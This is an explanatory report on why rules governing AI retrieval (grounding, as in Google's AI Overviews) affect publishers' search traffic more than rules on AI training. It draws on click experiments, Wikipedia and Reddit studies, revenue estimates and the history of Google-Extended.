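# Why Rules on AI Retrieval Can Matter More Than Rules on AI Training for Publishers' Traffic

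## How AI systems use web pages, and how publishers earn from visits

AI companies use web pages to train models and to answer questions. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of text, before anyone uses the model. In grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves pages when a person asks a question, and a model writes an answer from their contents. Laws, company settings and contracts now govern both uses, and some treat them as one. The two affect a publisher's visitor numbers quite differently, because readers see a grounded answer before they reach the page, while training happens out of their sight, usually months earlier. This report uses "publisher" broadly. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a set of rules for Google from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), applies the word to anyone who makes content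 available on the web, from a hobbyist with a gardening site to a national newspaper.

If such a gardening site has a good page on lawn weeds and a person types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, the page can contribute to the answer through training, retrieval, or both.

### Training and fine-tuning

Some months before the search, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) copied the gardening page, and the company added its text to a training set with text from an enormous number of other pages. Software split the text into short fragments. The model predicted each fragment from the ones before it, and a training program adjusted the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right fragment more likely. After a great many of these adjustments, the model can write fluent paragraphs about moss and clover.

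Training on the gardening page slightly changes many of the model's parameters. Nothing in the model connects a sentence about clover to the site that published it, so an answer from the parameters alone ordinarily comes without a link. Such an answer also relies on old material, because the parameters contain no information about events after the training data ends. A web consultant quoted in Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing* says training data tends to be up to six months old.

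Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text for a purpose such as writing short summaries of search results. The CMA counts it as training. Several publishers had pressed the regulator to cover it, arguing that Google could otherwise fine-tune on the pages of sites that had refused grounding. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a refusal does not require Google to remove content that a model has already been trained on.

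### Grounding, step by step

Grounding starts when the person presses Enter. Google may place an AI Overview, a generated answer with links to sources, on its ordinary results page. It introduced AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, replaces the list of results with a generated answer. Google describes the process in its guide for website owners, and for the lawn question it works roughly as follows.

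1. Google's systems decide whether to generate an answer at all.
2. A model turns the question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Its own examples for the lawn question include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".
3. Google's ranking systems look for relevant, current pages in the search index, the stored copy of the web that also feeds the ordinary results.
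4. The system picks out the specific information it needs from those pages. Many grounding systems do this by converting the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeping the passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's.
5. The model writes an answer with the chosen material in front of it. Its parameters stay as they were.
6. The page displays the answer with citations, which are links to supporting pages.

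If the gardening page gets through steps 3 and 4, its advice on clover may appear in the answer a few seconds after the question, perhaps with a link. That advice could include changes the site made that morning.

The decision in step 1 depends heavily on how the search is worded. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview on 13.7 percent of them, and on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Trending searches lean towards news, sport and celebrities, so neither figure describes all Google searches, but a site that gets its visits from "how do I" questions is more exposed than one that people look for by name. About 30 percent of the domains cited in the AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Query fan-out may explain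 part of that, since the system also draws on results for searches the user never typed.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

All of this depends on crawlers, which websites usually instruct through robots.txt, a small text file that names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch. Whoever runs the crawler chooses whether to comply. Site owners used robots.txt for search engines long before anyone trained language models, and Google, in *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, recommends it for opting out of training.

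Publishers now want to control how companies use their pages, but robots.txt was designed to control which pages crawlers fetch. After a single visit by one crawler, a company can list a page in search results, draw on it to answer questions and train AI models on it. Blocking that crawler stops all three uses, and a site that blocks Googlebot, Google's main crawler, risks losing search traffic.

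OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for search. Google instead lets sites list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, although no crawler has that name. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a site that bars Google-Extended from its directory of paywalled articles. Google's usual crawlers can still fetch those articles, and the rule limits only what Google does with them afterwards. For AI Overviews and AI Mode, however, Google's *AI features and your website* referred site owners to the rules for Googlebot itself, saying that AI is "built into Search". Google has since added a separate switch.

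### What a visit is worth

Suppose the person clicks through to the gardening page. Advertisers pay a price per thousand ads shown, known as the CPM. Because one page carries several ads, publishers often track revenue per thousand page views instead, which is earnings divided by page views, multiplied by 1,000. In an example from Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)*, $0.15 from 25 page views works out to $6 per thousand.

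Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, use industry benchmarks to estimate a typical range for publishers' ad revenue. They assume that a page has 5.22 ad slots, that 75 to 90 percent of them sell, that advertisers pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads shown (the CPM), and that the publisher keeps 70 percent. This gives $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views. News sites average 1.52 pages per visit, according to *News Publisher Ad Revenue Monetization Strategy* (2026) by Playwire, a company that sells advertising technology. At that average, the range would be about $14 to $47 per thousand visits, or 1.4 to 4.7 cents per visit.

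Counting all income gives a higher figure. PwC's *Impact of Global Web Traffic on Revenue of News Publishers* (2024), a study that Google commissioned, compared revenue and traffic at 218 news publishers in 38 countries during 2021 and 2022. Other things equal, 10 percent more traffic was associated with 3.34 percent more revenue, from which PwC calculated that a visit brought in 6 to 8 cents. The value was 12 to 14 cents for sites that admit only paying subscribers and 4 to 6 cents for free sites, which just overlaps with the top of the advertising range. These estimates may partly reflect a newspaper's reputation, which can attract both readers and revenue. PwC's model controls for factors such as national income, print circulation and paywalls, but not reputation. The average also mixes readers who type in the newspaper's address with those who arrive from a search.

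PwC links the higher value of paywalled sites to subscription income. When a reader returns for a third article, the publisher can ask them to subscribe, and records of what visitors read help it decide when to ask and at what price. One Canadian publisher in the PwC study feeds this data into a paywall that automatically adjusts articles and payment options. Agarwal and Sen, who ran an experiment on AI Overviews in early 2026, add that visits build brand recognition and help publishers learn what their audience wants. Advertising revenue per page view does not include these benefits.

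A company with other income can survive losing search visits. At People Inc., the American magazine group, advertising revenue fell 3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors the dip was "volume not rate-related", meaning the company showed fewer ads at much the same prices, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*. Google's share of visits to the company's core sites fell from 55 percent in early 2024 to 25 percent in early 2026, according to Press Gazette's *Beyond websites*, yet digital revenue in that 2026 quarter was 8 percent higher than a year before. Licensing, marketing income and readers on services like Apple News made up the difference, and a hobby site rarely has any of these.

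### The visit equation

How many visits a site gets from search depends on the number of searches, on how often a generated answer appears, and on how many people click in each case:

visits = searches × [(1 − a) × c0 + a × c1]

Here *a* is the share of searches with a generated answer, c0 is the click rate without one and c1 is the click rate with one. The click rate for a single site is the share of relevant searches that end in a visit to that site, and the rate for the web as a whole is the share that end in a visit to any outside site. The overall rate is now a little under a third. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found a visit after 31.1 percent of Google searches on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68 percent of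 US Google searches in early 2026 were zero-click, with no click through to any website.

Here is the formula applied to invented but plausible numbers. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask Google about lawn weeds, and 65 percent of them see a generated answer. The gardening site gets a click from 5 percent of searches without an answer and 3 percent of searches with one. It then receives 10,000 × (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.03) = 370 visits, compared with 500 if there were no generated answers. If answers appeared on only 13.7 percent of the searches, the site would get 473 visits, and its owner might never notice the loss.

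The formula does not require c1 to be lower than c0. Google says AI Overviews send people to helpful pages, and there is some precedent for this. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recount that traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain. But a news aggregator mostly displays links, while an AI Overview may leave the reader with nothing more to look up. Comparing raw click rates can't show whether overviews reduce clicks, because Google chooses which searches get one and may choose searches that already produced few clicks. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by removing AI Overviews at random for some users, and found that when an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 percent.

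Grounding affects both *a* and c1. When Google extends grounded answers to more kinds of question, *a* rises, and when the answers become fuller or sit higher on the page, c1 falls. A site's permission to train is not in the formula and can matter only indirectly. Better training improves models, which may lead Google to show answers more often or give readers less reason to click. Training also reduces the number of searches by letting chatbots answer some questions that people would otherwise have typed into a search engine.

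Shi and colleagues studied that last effect in 45,386 US households. Conventional searches rose briefly after a household took up ChatGPT, then fell by about 39 percent of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. Households that take up a chatbot may be changing their habits in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at a change that users did not choose. In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Among households already using ChatGPT without an account, conventional searches showed no detectable change overall, though they fell by 35.8 percent among those that had searched little before. Questions about current prices or events need retrieval, so even this effect depends partly on grounding.

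Chatbots send few of these readers back to publishers. In the same data, 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions came with a visit to an outside site, though many sessions involved no web search. Chartbeat, which measures publishers' audiences, found that chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' page views from referrals, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

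Most rules on training only let each site withhold its own pages. If one gardening site does so, the next model will be almost exactly as good at describing clover. AI answers do depend on training as a whole, since without it there would be no model to write them.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

The effect of any law, company setting or contract depends on which terms of the equation it changes, and by how much. People confuse three of these changes in public debate, but each affects the gardening site's numbers differently.

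| Change | *a* | c1 | Visits per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3% | 370 |
| The site refuses training | 65% | 3% | 370 |
| The site alone refuses grounding | 65% | about 2.8% | about 357 |
| Generated answers disappear for everyone | 0% | does not apply | 500 |

If a site refuses training, Google can still retrieve, summarise and cite its pages. According to Google's help pages, the control for AI answers in Search does not affect training, for which Google directs publishers to a separate control, Google-Extended.

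If only this site refuses grounding, the person asking about weeds most likely still sees an answer, written from other gardening sites. The refusing site loses its citation but keeps its place among the ordinary links below. The 2.8 percent in the table is based on the site losing every click its citation would have brought, at the rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where citations accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks. Some of those readers might use the ordinary link instead, which would make the loss smaller. A site with information that nobody else has could even gain, because the answer would be worse without it, but this doesn't apply to lawn weeds, which other sites also cover.

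The full 500 visits return only if the answer disappears for everyone, which is the change Agarwal and Sen's experiment imitated. Their 39.8 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of what a single publisher would regain by opting out, and they warn that opting out alone may not solve the problem. The researchers note that answers could get worse if many good sites opted out, and since Google says it shows AI Overviews only where they add something to ordinary results, it might then show fewer of them. That would lower *a* for every site, including those that had not opted out.

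## Google's AI Overviews: what generated answers do to clicks

The 39.8 percent fall in clicks comes from the first randomised experiment on AI Overviews. Publishers previously had complaints and traffic charts but little proof of the effect. In September 2025, the US judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to make the company let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products. He wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment supplies the evidence Mehta lacked.

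### Hiding the overview

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited people in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their desktop computer for more than filling in surveys. Each installed a browser extension built for the study, which checked the previous 20 days of browsing and rejected anyone with fewer than 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites or 10 active days. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study, according to the trade news site PPC Land's coverage of the paper's June revision. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, in the AEA RCT Registry.

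The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, it left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. Each person took part for two weeks, and data collection ended on 10 February. Afterwards, more than 95 percent of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so few of them could have changed their behaviour because they knew an overview was missing.

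Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. The extension recorded this even when it went on to hide the overview, which allowed the researchers to compare searches of the same kind. These are the averages from the April 2026 version of the paper, based on 70,132 searches:

| | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
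| Google produced an overview: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced an overview: clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Google produced no overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overview cut clicks to outside sites by 38 percent and raised zero-click searches by 33 percent. The 0.38 click rate includes clicks on the overview's own citations, so those links did not come close to replacing the lost visits. In the June revision, which uses 68,089 searches, the click rate is 0.37 with the overview and 0.62 without it, a fall of 39.8 percent, and zero-click searches rise by 34.5 percent.

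When Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. Their figures, 0.63 and 0.66, were close enough that the difference could be chance.

The same figures are evidence that, on average, Google was not putting overviews on searches that would have drawn few clicks anyway. With the overview hidden, searches that would have shown one produced 0.61 clicks, about the same as the 0.63 for searches that never had one. This makes older, cruder comparisons more credible. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center panel of 900 US adults, people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one.

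### Which clicks disappear

More than 80 percent of overviews appeared at the top of the page, above every ordinary result, and only these measurably reduced clicks. People clicked 0.32 times per search with an overview at the top and 0.60 times when the extension hid it. When the overview was further down, they clicked 0.68 times with it shown and 0.69 times with it hidden. Agarwal and Sen caution that this doesn't show that moving overviews down the page would give publishers their visits back. Google decides where each overview goes, and the searches where it chooses a lower spot may be different. No one has yet randomly varied where overviews appear.

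Sites at the top of the results lose the most. In the experiment, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search with an overview above it and 0.23 without one, a loss of about half. That is between the two estimates for top-ranking pages from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, of 34.5 percent in April 2025 and 58 percent in February 2026.

Informational searches, such as the one about lawn weeds, made up 71 percent of the sample, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search. The researchers could not detect an effect on searches where people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had far fewer of those.

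Some people rely on overviews more than others. Hiding them added about 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. The gap was similar in size between people comfortable using AI tools (0.28) and those less comfortable (0.15). Gender and race made little difference.

The AI Mode group clicked least, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the ordinary Google group. The researchers counted each conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so the true rate is probably lower. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the ordinary group. Because the people who left probably disliked AI Mode most, Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

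A second team has since run its own randomised experiment. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published it in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, puts the loss at about 40 percent of clicks in both experiments. Because the two teams got nearly the same number, a fault in one team's software or an unusual group of volunteers is unlikely to explain the drop.

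### Why Wikipedia lost less

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied the same question from the publisher's side, using public records of visits from search engines to each Wikipedia article. Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024 but did not make them a default in the European Union until early 2025. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared search visits to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles, and to the English and French versions of about 530,000, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. An earlier draft put the fall at about 15 percent, and other papers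 still cite that figure.

Wikipedia's 5 percent loss and the experiment's 38 percent loss cover different sets of searches. The experiment's figure covers only searches where an overview appeared, while Wikipedia's covers visits from every search engine in every country, and most of those visitors never saw an overview. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and about 18 percent of Google searches in the Pew panel produced an overview. If each of those overviews cut clicks by 38 percent, Wikipedia's expected loss would be 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.38, or about 2.7 percent. Its actual loss was larger than this rough estimate, which is plausible because Wikipedia answers the kind of factual question that tends to produce an overview, and because Google extended overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024.

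The direction of the Wikipedia result is more certain than its size. The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving together if Google had not launched AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the effect might vanish if the two had drifted apart by a little more than 40 percent of the largest shift seen before the launch, or 35 percent in the French comparison. Comparing English articles with Japanese ones instead gave an estimated fall of 16.5 percent, but they give that figure less weight because the readers differ more and the period is shorter.

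### Why Reddit gained

After Google expanded AI Overviews abroad in August 2024, daily comments rose by 12.0 percent in the Reddit communities that overviews could cite, relative to those they could not, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). The study followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Its comparison group was communities with sexual or other adult content, which Google includes in its ordinary results but keeps out of AI Overviews under its policies. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most.

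Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what people go to Reddit to read. A summary can't replace an argument about whether clover belongs in a lawn as easily as it can replace a fact, and someone who sees a line from that argument in an overview may want to read the rest. Comments rose 2.3 times as much in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in communities that mostly exchange facts.

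Reddit also had fewer clicks to lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that it rarely ranks at the top of ordinary results but is among the sources that overviews cite most often, following a deal to share its data with Google. The clicks lost in the experiment came mainly from the top few results. Wikipedia ranks near the top for a vast number of searches, so it had many of those clicks, and being cited often did not make up for losing them.

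These results don't show that Reddit received more visits. Zhang and colleagues counted comments, and a site's regulars can comment more even as fewer casual readers visit. Some Reddit shareholders are suing the company over traffic they believe it lost to AI Overviews. The gain in comments may not last, either. After Google launched the conversational AI Mode, the extra commenting in opinion and experience communities, compared with fact-based ones, disappeared, and their lead in the number of commenters shrank by 59 percent.

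### Google's reply

When Pew published its figures in 2025, Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative. In a statement that Search Engine Roundtable printed, Google said that AI features lead people to ask more questions, which creates new opportunities for websites, and that it had seen no significant drop in overall web traffic. It has also argued that the remaining clicks are better. More recently, it disputed how the Wikipedia study measured search visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

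If overviews led people to search much more, a lower click rate per search could still produce as many visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who didn't, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 fewer to 22 more. To make up for a drop from 0.61 to 0.38 clicks per search, the number of searches with an overview would have to rise by 60 percent. If it rose by 10 percent, outside sites would still lose about 31 percent of their clicks from these searches.

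Extra searching did make up the difference in one setting. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment in which some readers of a news site got AI answers when they used the site's own search. They read 18.2 percent fewer articles per search but made 29.4 percent more searches, and ended up reading 5.9 percent more articles each. That publisher owned both the search box and all the articles the answers cited, whereas Google's users can search more without any one publisher gaining from it.

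The argument about better clicks comes mainly from Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products. She says overviews remove "bounce clicks", where a person lands on a page, picks up one fact and leaves within seconds. Agarwal and Sen could test this because their extension recorded what people did after clicking. They found no meaningful difference between people who saw overviews and people who didn't in how often they used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, or how long they stayed.

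To see how much of a problem this is for Reid's argument, suppose that 20 percent of the clicks people still make when they see an overview are bounces. Overviews remove about 40 percent of the clicks people make without them. If all of the removed clicks were bounces, people who never saw an overview would bounce 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100) instead of 20 percent, a gap that would be hard to miss. Reid could still be right about something the researchers did not measure, such as how many visitors go on to buy a product or subscribe.

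Google could also defend overviews by arguing that users like them, even if publishers don't. But in the survey at the end of the experiment, people with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings, around 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easily they found it. These ratings might miss a small benefit, such as a few seconds saved on each search.

Google's statement about overall web traffic and the experiment could both be true. The number of searches may have grown for other reasons, and total traffic includes visits to shops, banks and government offices as well as publishers. Outsiders can't check, because Google has not released the figures. When The Economist asked about a fall in search traffic, Google denied a "dramatic decline" but would not share its data, 9to5Google reports.

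### What two weeks on a desktop cannot show

All the volunteers in Agarwal and Sen's experiment searched on desktop computers, so it provides no evidence about phones. An overview can fill a phone's whole screen, which might make people click even less, but phone users might also be more used to scrolling past things.

The volunteers may not be typical, even among desktop users. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that people who sign up for such an experiment are more active and knowledgeable than most. About 40 percent of searches in the ordinary Google group ended in a click to an outside site, compared with 31.1 percent in the household data of Shi and colleagues, though the two teams did not measure clicks in exactly the same way. Because people who click more have more clicks to lose, this difference would affect the estimated number of lost visits more than the percentage decline.

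Habits also change over longer periods than two weeks. The share of searches with overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent that October, according to figures from Semrush, a marketing software company, reported in AdExchanger. People may have been learning to use the links, or Google may have been adding overviews to searches where people click more, which would lower the share without anyone changing their behaviour. In the experiment, which took place in early 2026, volunteers still ended 72 percent of such searches without clicking.

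The experiment removed overviews for only a few hundred people, so the rest of the web did not change in response. If Google removed them for everyone, some users might take their questions to ChatGPT, and publishers would regain fewer visits than the experiment implies. Over several years, publishers with more visitors might write more pages, and Google might rank them differently. A short experiment is therefore good at measuring how an overview affects one search but poor at predicting what the web would look like without overviews.

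### From lost clicks to lost income

The April figures fit straight into the visit equation, with clicks to all outside sites taking the place of visits to one site. With *a*, the share of searches that get an overview, at 0.42, c0 at 0.61 and c1 at 0.38, it gives:

clicks per search = 0.58 × 0.61 + 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.51

Without overviews it would be 0.61, so the loss is about 16 percent. This assumes that searches which never get an overview also produce 0.61 clicks. The table above gives 0.63 or 0.66 for those searches, which is close enough for this estimate. Agarwal and Sen also report that the average over all searches was 0.52 clicks with overviews visible and 0.64 with them hidden, a fall of 19 percent. This fall is a little larger because it includes the chance difference between the two groups on searches where the extension did nothing.

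Now take a site that would get 100,000 visits a month from Google if there were no overviews, and suppose it earns $20 in advertising per thousand visits, a figure towards the lower end of the $14 to $47 range worked out earlier. It would make $2,000 a month from search. A 16 percent loss costs it about 15,800 visits and $317 a month, or $3,800 a year. Writing and hosting the pages costs the same as before, so all of that comes out of what the owner keeps. The answer depends heavily on how often the site's readers see an overview:

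| Share of searches with an overview | Visits lost per month | Income lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 5,200 | $103 |
| 42% (the experiment) | 15,800 | $317 |
| 64.7% (trending searches phrased as questions) | 24,400 | $488 |
| 100% | 37,700 | $754 |

The shares for trending searches come from Xu and colleagues, who also found that at least 50.6 percent of the pages that overviews cite carry display advertising, so their publishers lose income when they lose clicks. But people in the experiment clicked on Google's own ads about as often with an overview as without one, although these clicks were so rare that the researchers could have missed a small change.

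These calculations use the average loss across all outside sites. A site that usually comes first in the results would lose closer to half its clicks on affected searches, and a site that people look for by name might lose almost nothing. The calculations also leave out subscriptions and returning readers.

### Industry totals

Many publishers report losses much larger than 16 percent. Chartbeat found that referrals from Google Search fell by about 34 percent in a year, according to AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a summary of figures that Axios published. Referrals fell by 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones. Similarweb estimated that worldwide search traffic fell by about 15 percent in the year to June 2025. A survey of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next, which Xu and colleagues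 cite, found that Google referrals fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the year before.

These totals don't isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because nobody knows how many visits the publishers would have received without them. Over the same period, Google changed its rankings, some people took their questions to chatbots instead, and a year of election news gave way to an ordinary one. Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews did not arrive until two years into that period.

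The experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in search visits overviews could explain. Similarweb estimates that the share of US searches with an overview rose from 15 to 43 percent in the year to mid-2026, as Liu reports. Using the same click rates in the visit equation, a rise of that size would cut search visits by about 11 percent. Starting from no overviews, a 34 percent fall would require overviews on about 90 percent of the searches that lead to publishers. Even if every search had an overview, the average site would lose only 38 percent of its search visits, well short of the 60 percent fall at small publishers. Small publishers must have been losing search visits in other ways as well, unless overviews hurt them far more than they hurt the average site.

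## Google-Extended: a training opt-out that left AI Overviews untouched

Google announced Google-Extended on 28 September 2023, nearly eight months before AI Overviews reached all US users. *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) presented it as a response to publishers who wanted more say over generative AI. It let site owners choose whether their sites would help improve Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI, a service other companies use to build products on Google's models. To refuse, an owner adds two lines to robots.txt, one naming Google-Extended and one listing the parts of the site to withhold.

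Blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site in ordinary Google search. Google added a sentence saying so in February 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024). Of the 202,335 sites that Liu studied in 2026, 14,638 (about 7 percent) blocked Google-Extended. Nearly two thirds of those used a ready-made robots.txt from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, that blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click.

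### Which products it governs

Google-Extended limits which Google products may use the pages that Googlebot has copied. It covers some grounding as well as training, though many people took it to be only a training control because the 2023 announcement was about improving models. By December 2024, Google's list of its crawlers included the rule that Grounding with Google Search on Vertex AI, a tool that lets other companies' products draw on Google's index, skips pages that block Google-Extended. Google rewrote the description on 25 April 2025 in response to publishers' feedback, according to its *Changelog*. The new wording, reproduced in Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*, covers training future Gemini models for the Gemini app and Vertex AI, and grounding in both.

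Google Search is missing from that list. Google's own staff confirmed the gap under oath in 2025, at the US trial over what to do about its search monopoly. Their testimony and the documentation together give this picture:

| What Google does with a page | Does blocking Google-Extended stop it? |
|---|---|
| Trains Gemini models for the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Yes |
| Grounds answers in the Gemini app | Yes |
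| Grounds answers in other companies' products through Vertex AI | Yes |
| Trains or fine-tunes models for use in Search | No |
| Grounds AI Overviews and AI Mode | No |
| Lists the page in ordinary results | No |

A site that blocks Google-Extended therefore opts out of both training and grounding in Gemini, but the block doesn't affect either use in Search. A publisher worried about visits would benefit more from an opt-out that covered Search, because people who would otherwise have clicked on its link are looking at Google's results page.

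### The Financial Times and Google at the House of Lords

On 18 October 2024, the Financial Times complained to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into the future of news, that Google-Extended applied only to training. The newspaper wrote that Google was still using content collected by its search crawler to help its own and other companies' models answer questions in real time, and that a publisher could prevent this only by leaving Google Search entirely.

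On 20 November, Google replied in its *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) that this was "not an accurate description of how our products work". It explained that Grounding on Vertex AI leaves out sites that block Google-Extended, and that those sites stay in Search.

Google was right about Vertex AI, and so about the other companies' models that the Financial Times had mentioned. But it did not claim to the committee that Google-Extended kept a site out of AI Overviews, and pointed instead to controls that limit how much of a page's text appears in search results. The newspaper was right that Google-Extended didn't help with AI Overviews, the product that affects visits most. It overstated only in saying that leaving Search was the sole alternative.

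*How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes Matt Rogerson, who runs public policy at the Financial Times, calling the result an "unenviable choice". A publisher could disappear from the search engine that more than 90 percent of people in Britain use, or let Google keep taking its work without payment. Rogerson also worried about the market for licences, because an AI company has little reason to buy what it can already take.

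### What it cost to leave AI Overviews

Before 2026 a site could keep itself out of AI Overviews in two ways. It could disappear from Google altogether by blocking Googlebot or marking its pages "noindex", or it could add a "nosnippet" tag to its pages to remove its snippets, the lines of text that Google shows under a link. The tag worked because Google cites a page in an overview only if the page is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet.

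A listing without a snippet gives people less reason to click. The CMA points to a 2019 experiment in which Google showed less of each news result. Even a "moderate" version, which still showed the publication's title, the address and video thumbnails, cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent. People went to non-news sites, social media and video sites instead, and searched more.

The table applies these costs to the site from the previous section, which would get 100,000 visits a month from Google without overviews and gets about 84,200 when 42 percent of searches show one. The site earns $20 per thousand visits.

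| Control | Out of AI Overviews? | Visits per month | Income per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 84,200 | $1,680 |
| Block Google-Extended | No | 84,200 | $1,680 |
| Remove snippets | Yes | 46,300 | $930 |
| Block Googlebot | Yes | Close to none | Close to none |

The third row assumes that the whole 45 percent loss applies to this site, which may be too pessimistic because Google's experiment covered news and changed more than the snippet. But removing snippets would not be worthwhile even if the loss were much smaller. If overviews appeared on every search, the average site would lose 38 percent of its visits. A publisher that removed its snippets could lose more than that, and an overview written from other sites' pages would still appear above its link.

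Google also offered a narrower tag, "data-nosnippet", which hides chosen passages. The gardening site could use it to withhold its paragraph on clover and leave the rest available. But the passage most useful for an overview is often also the one that would persuade someone to click.

Few sites accepted these drawbacks. Only 0.2 percent of the search listings in Liu's data had no snippet. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA in 2025 that giving up Google's search crawling was "not commercially viable".

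AI Overviews still cited sites that blocked Google-Extended. When such a site ranked in the top ten results on a page with an overview, the overview cited it 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers. Liu took these figures from results pages captured before 31 August 2026, when Google opened a separate switch to all sites. If blocking Google-Extended had kept sites out of overviews, the 40 percent figure would have been close to zero. The seven-point gap does not show that blocking had a partial effect, because the two groups contain different kinds of site and overviews may cite some kinds more than others.

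### The "hard red line"

Google had considered a finer control. In April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched across the US, product management director Chetna Bindra prepared slides on what to offer publishers. Google was then calling the overviews Search Generative Experience (SGE). The slides became public in 2025 as evidence in the search case.

The slides set out six options, running from no change to a full separation of uses. Google's own text and the list in Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites* describe them roughly as follows:

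1. Change nothing, and let unhappy publishers leave the index. Bindra's slides labelled this "likely unstable".
2. Add no new controls, but tell publishers that "nosnippet" limits more than display.
3. Let publishers exclude sections of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let them stay out of features that give direct answers, while keeping their ordinary snippets and ranking.
5. Let them stay out of the generated answers only. Google would still train on their content.
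6. Separate grounding from training, so that a publisher could refuse to have its pages retrieved for generated answers.

The slides recommended the second option and marked the sixth a "hard red line". Google should "silently update" its position, with "no public announcement", and staff should avoid telling publishers that "nosnippet" opted them out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation". That phrase could refer to Google's own sales, since it already provided grounding to developers through Vertex AI, or to the prospect of publishers asking for payment. Either way, Google saw that permission to retrieve a page had its own value.

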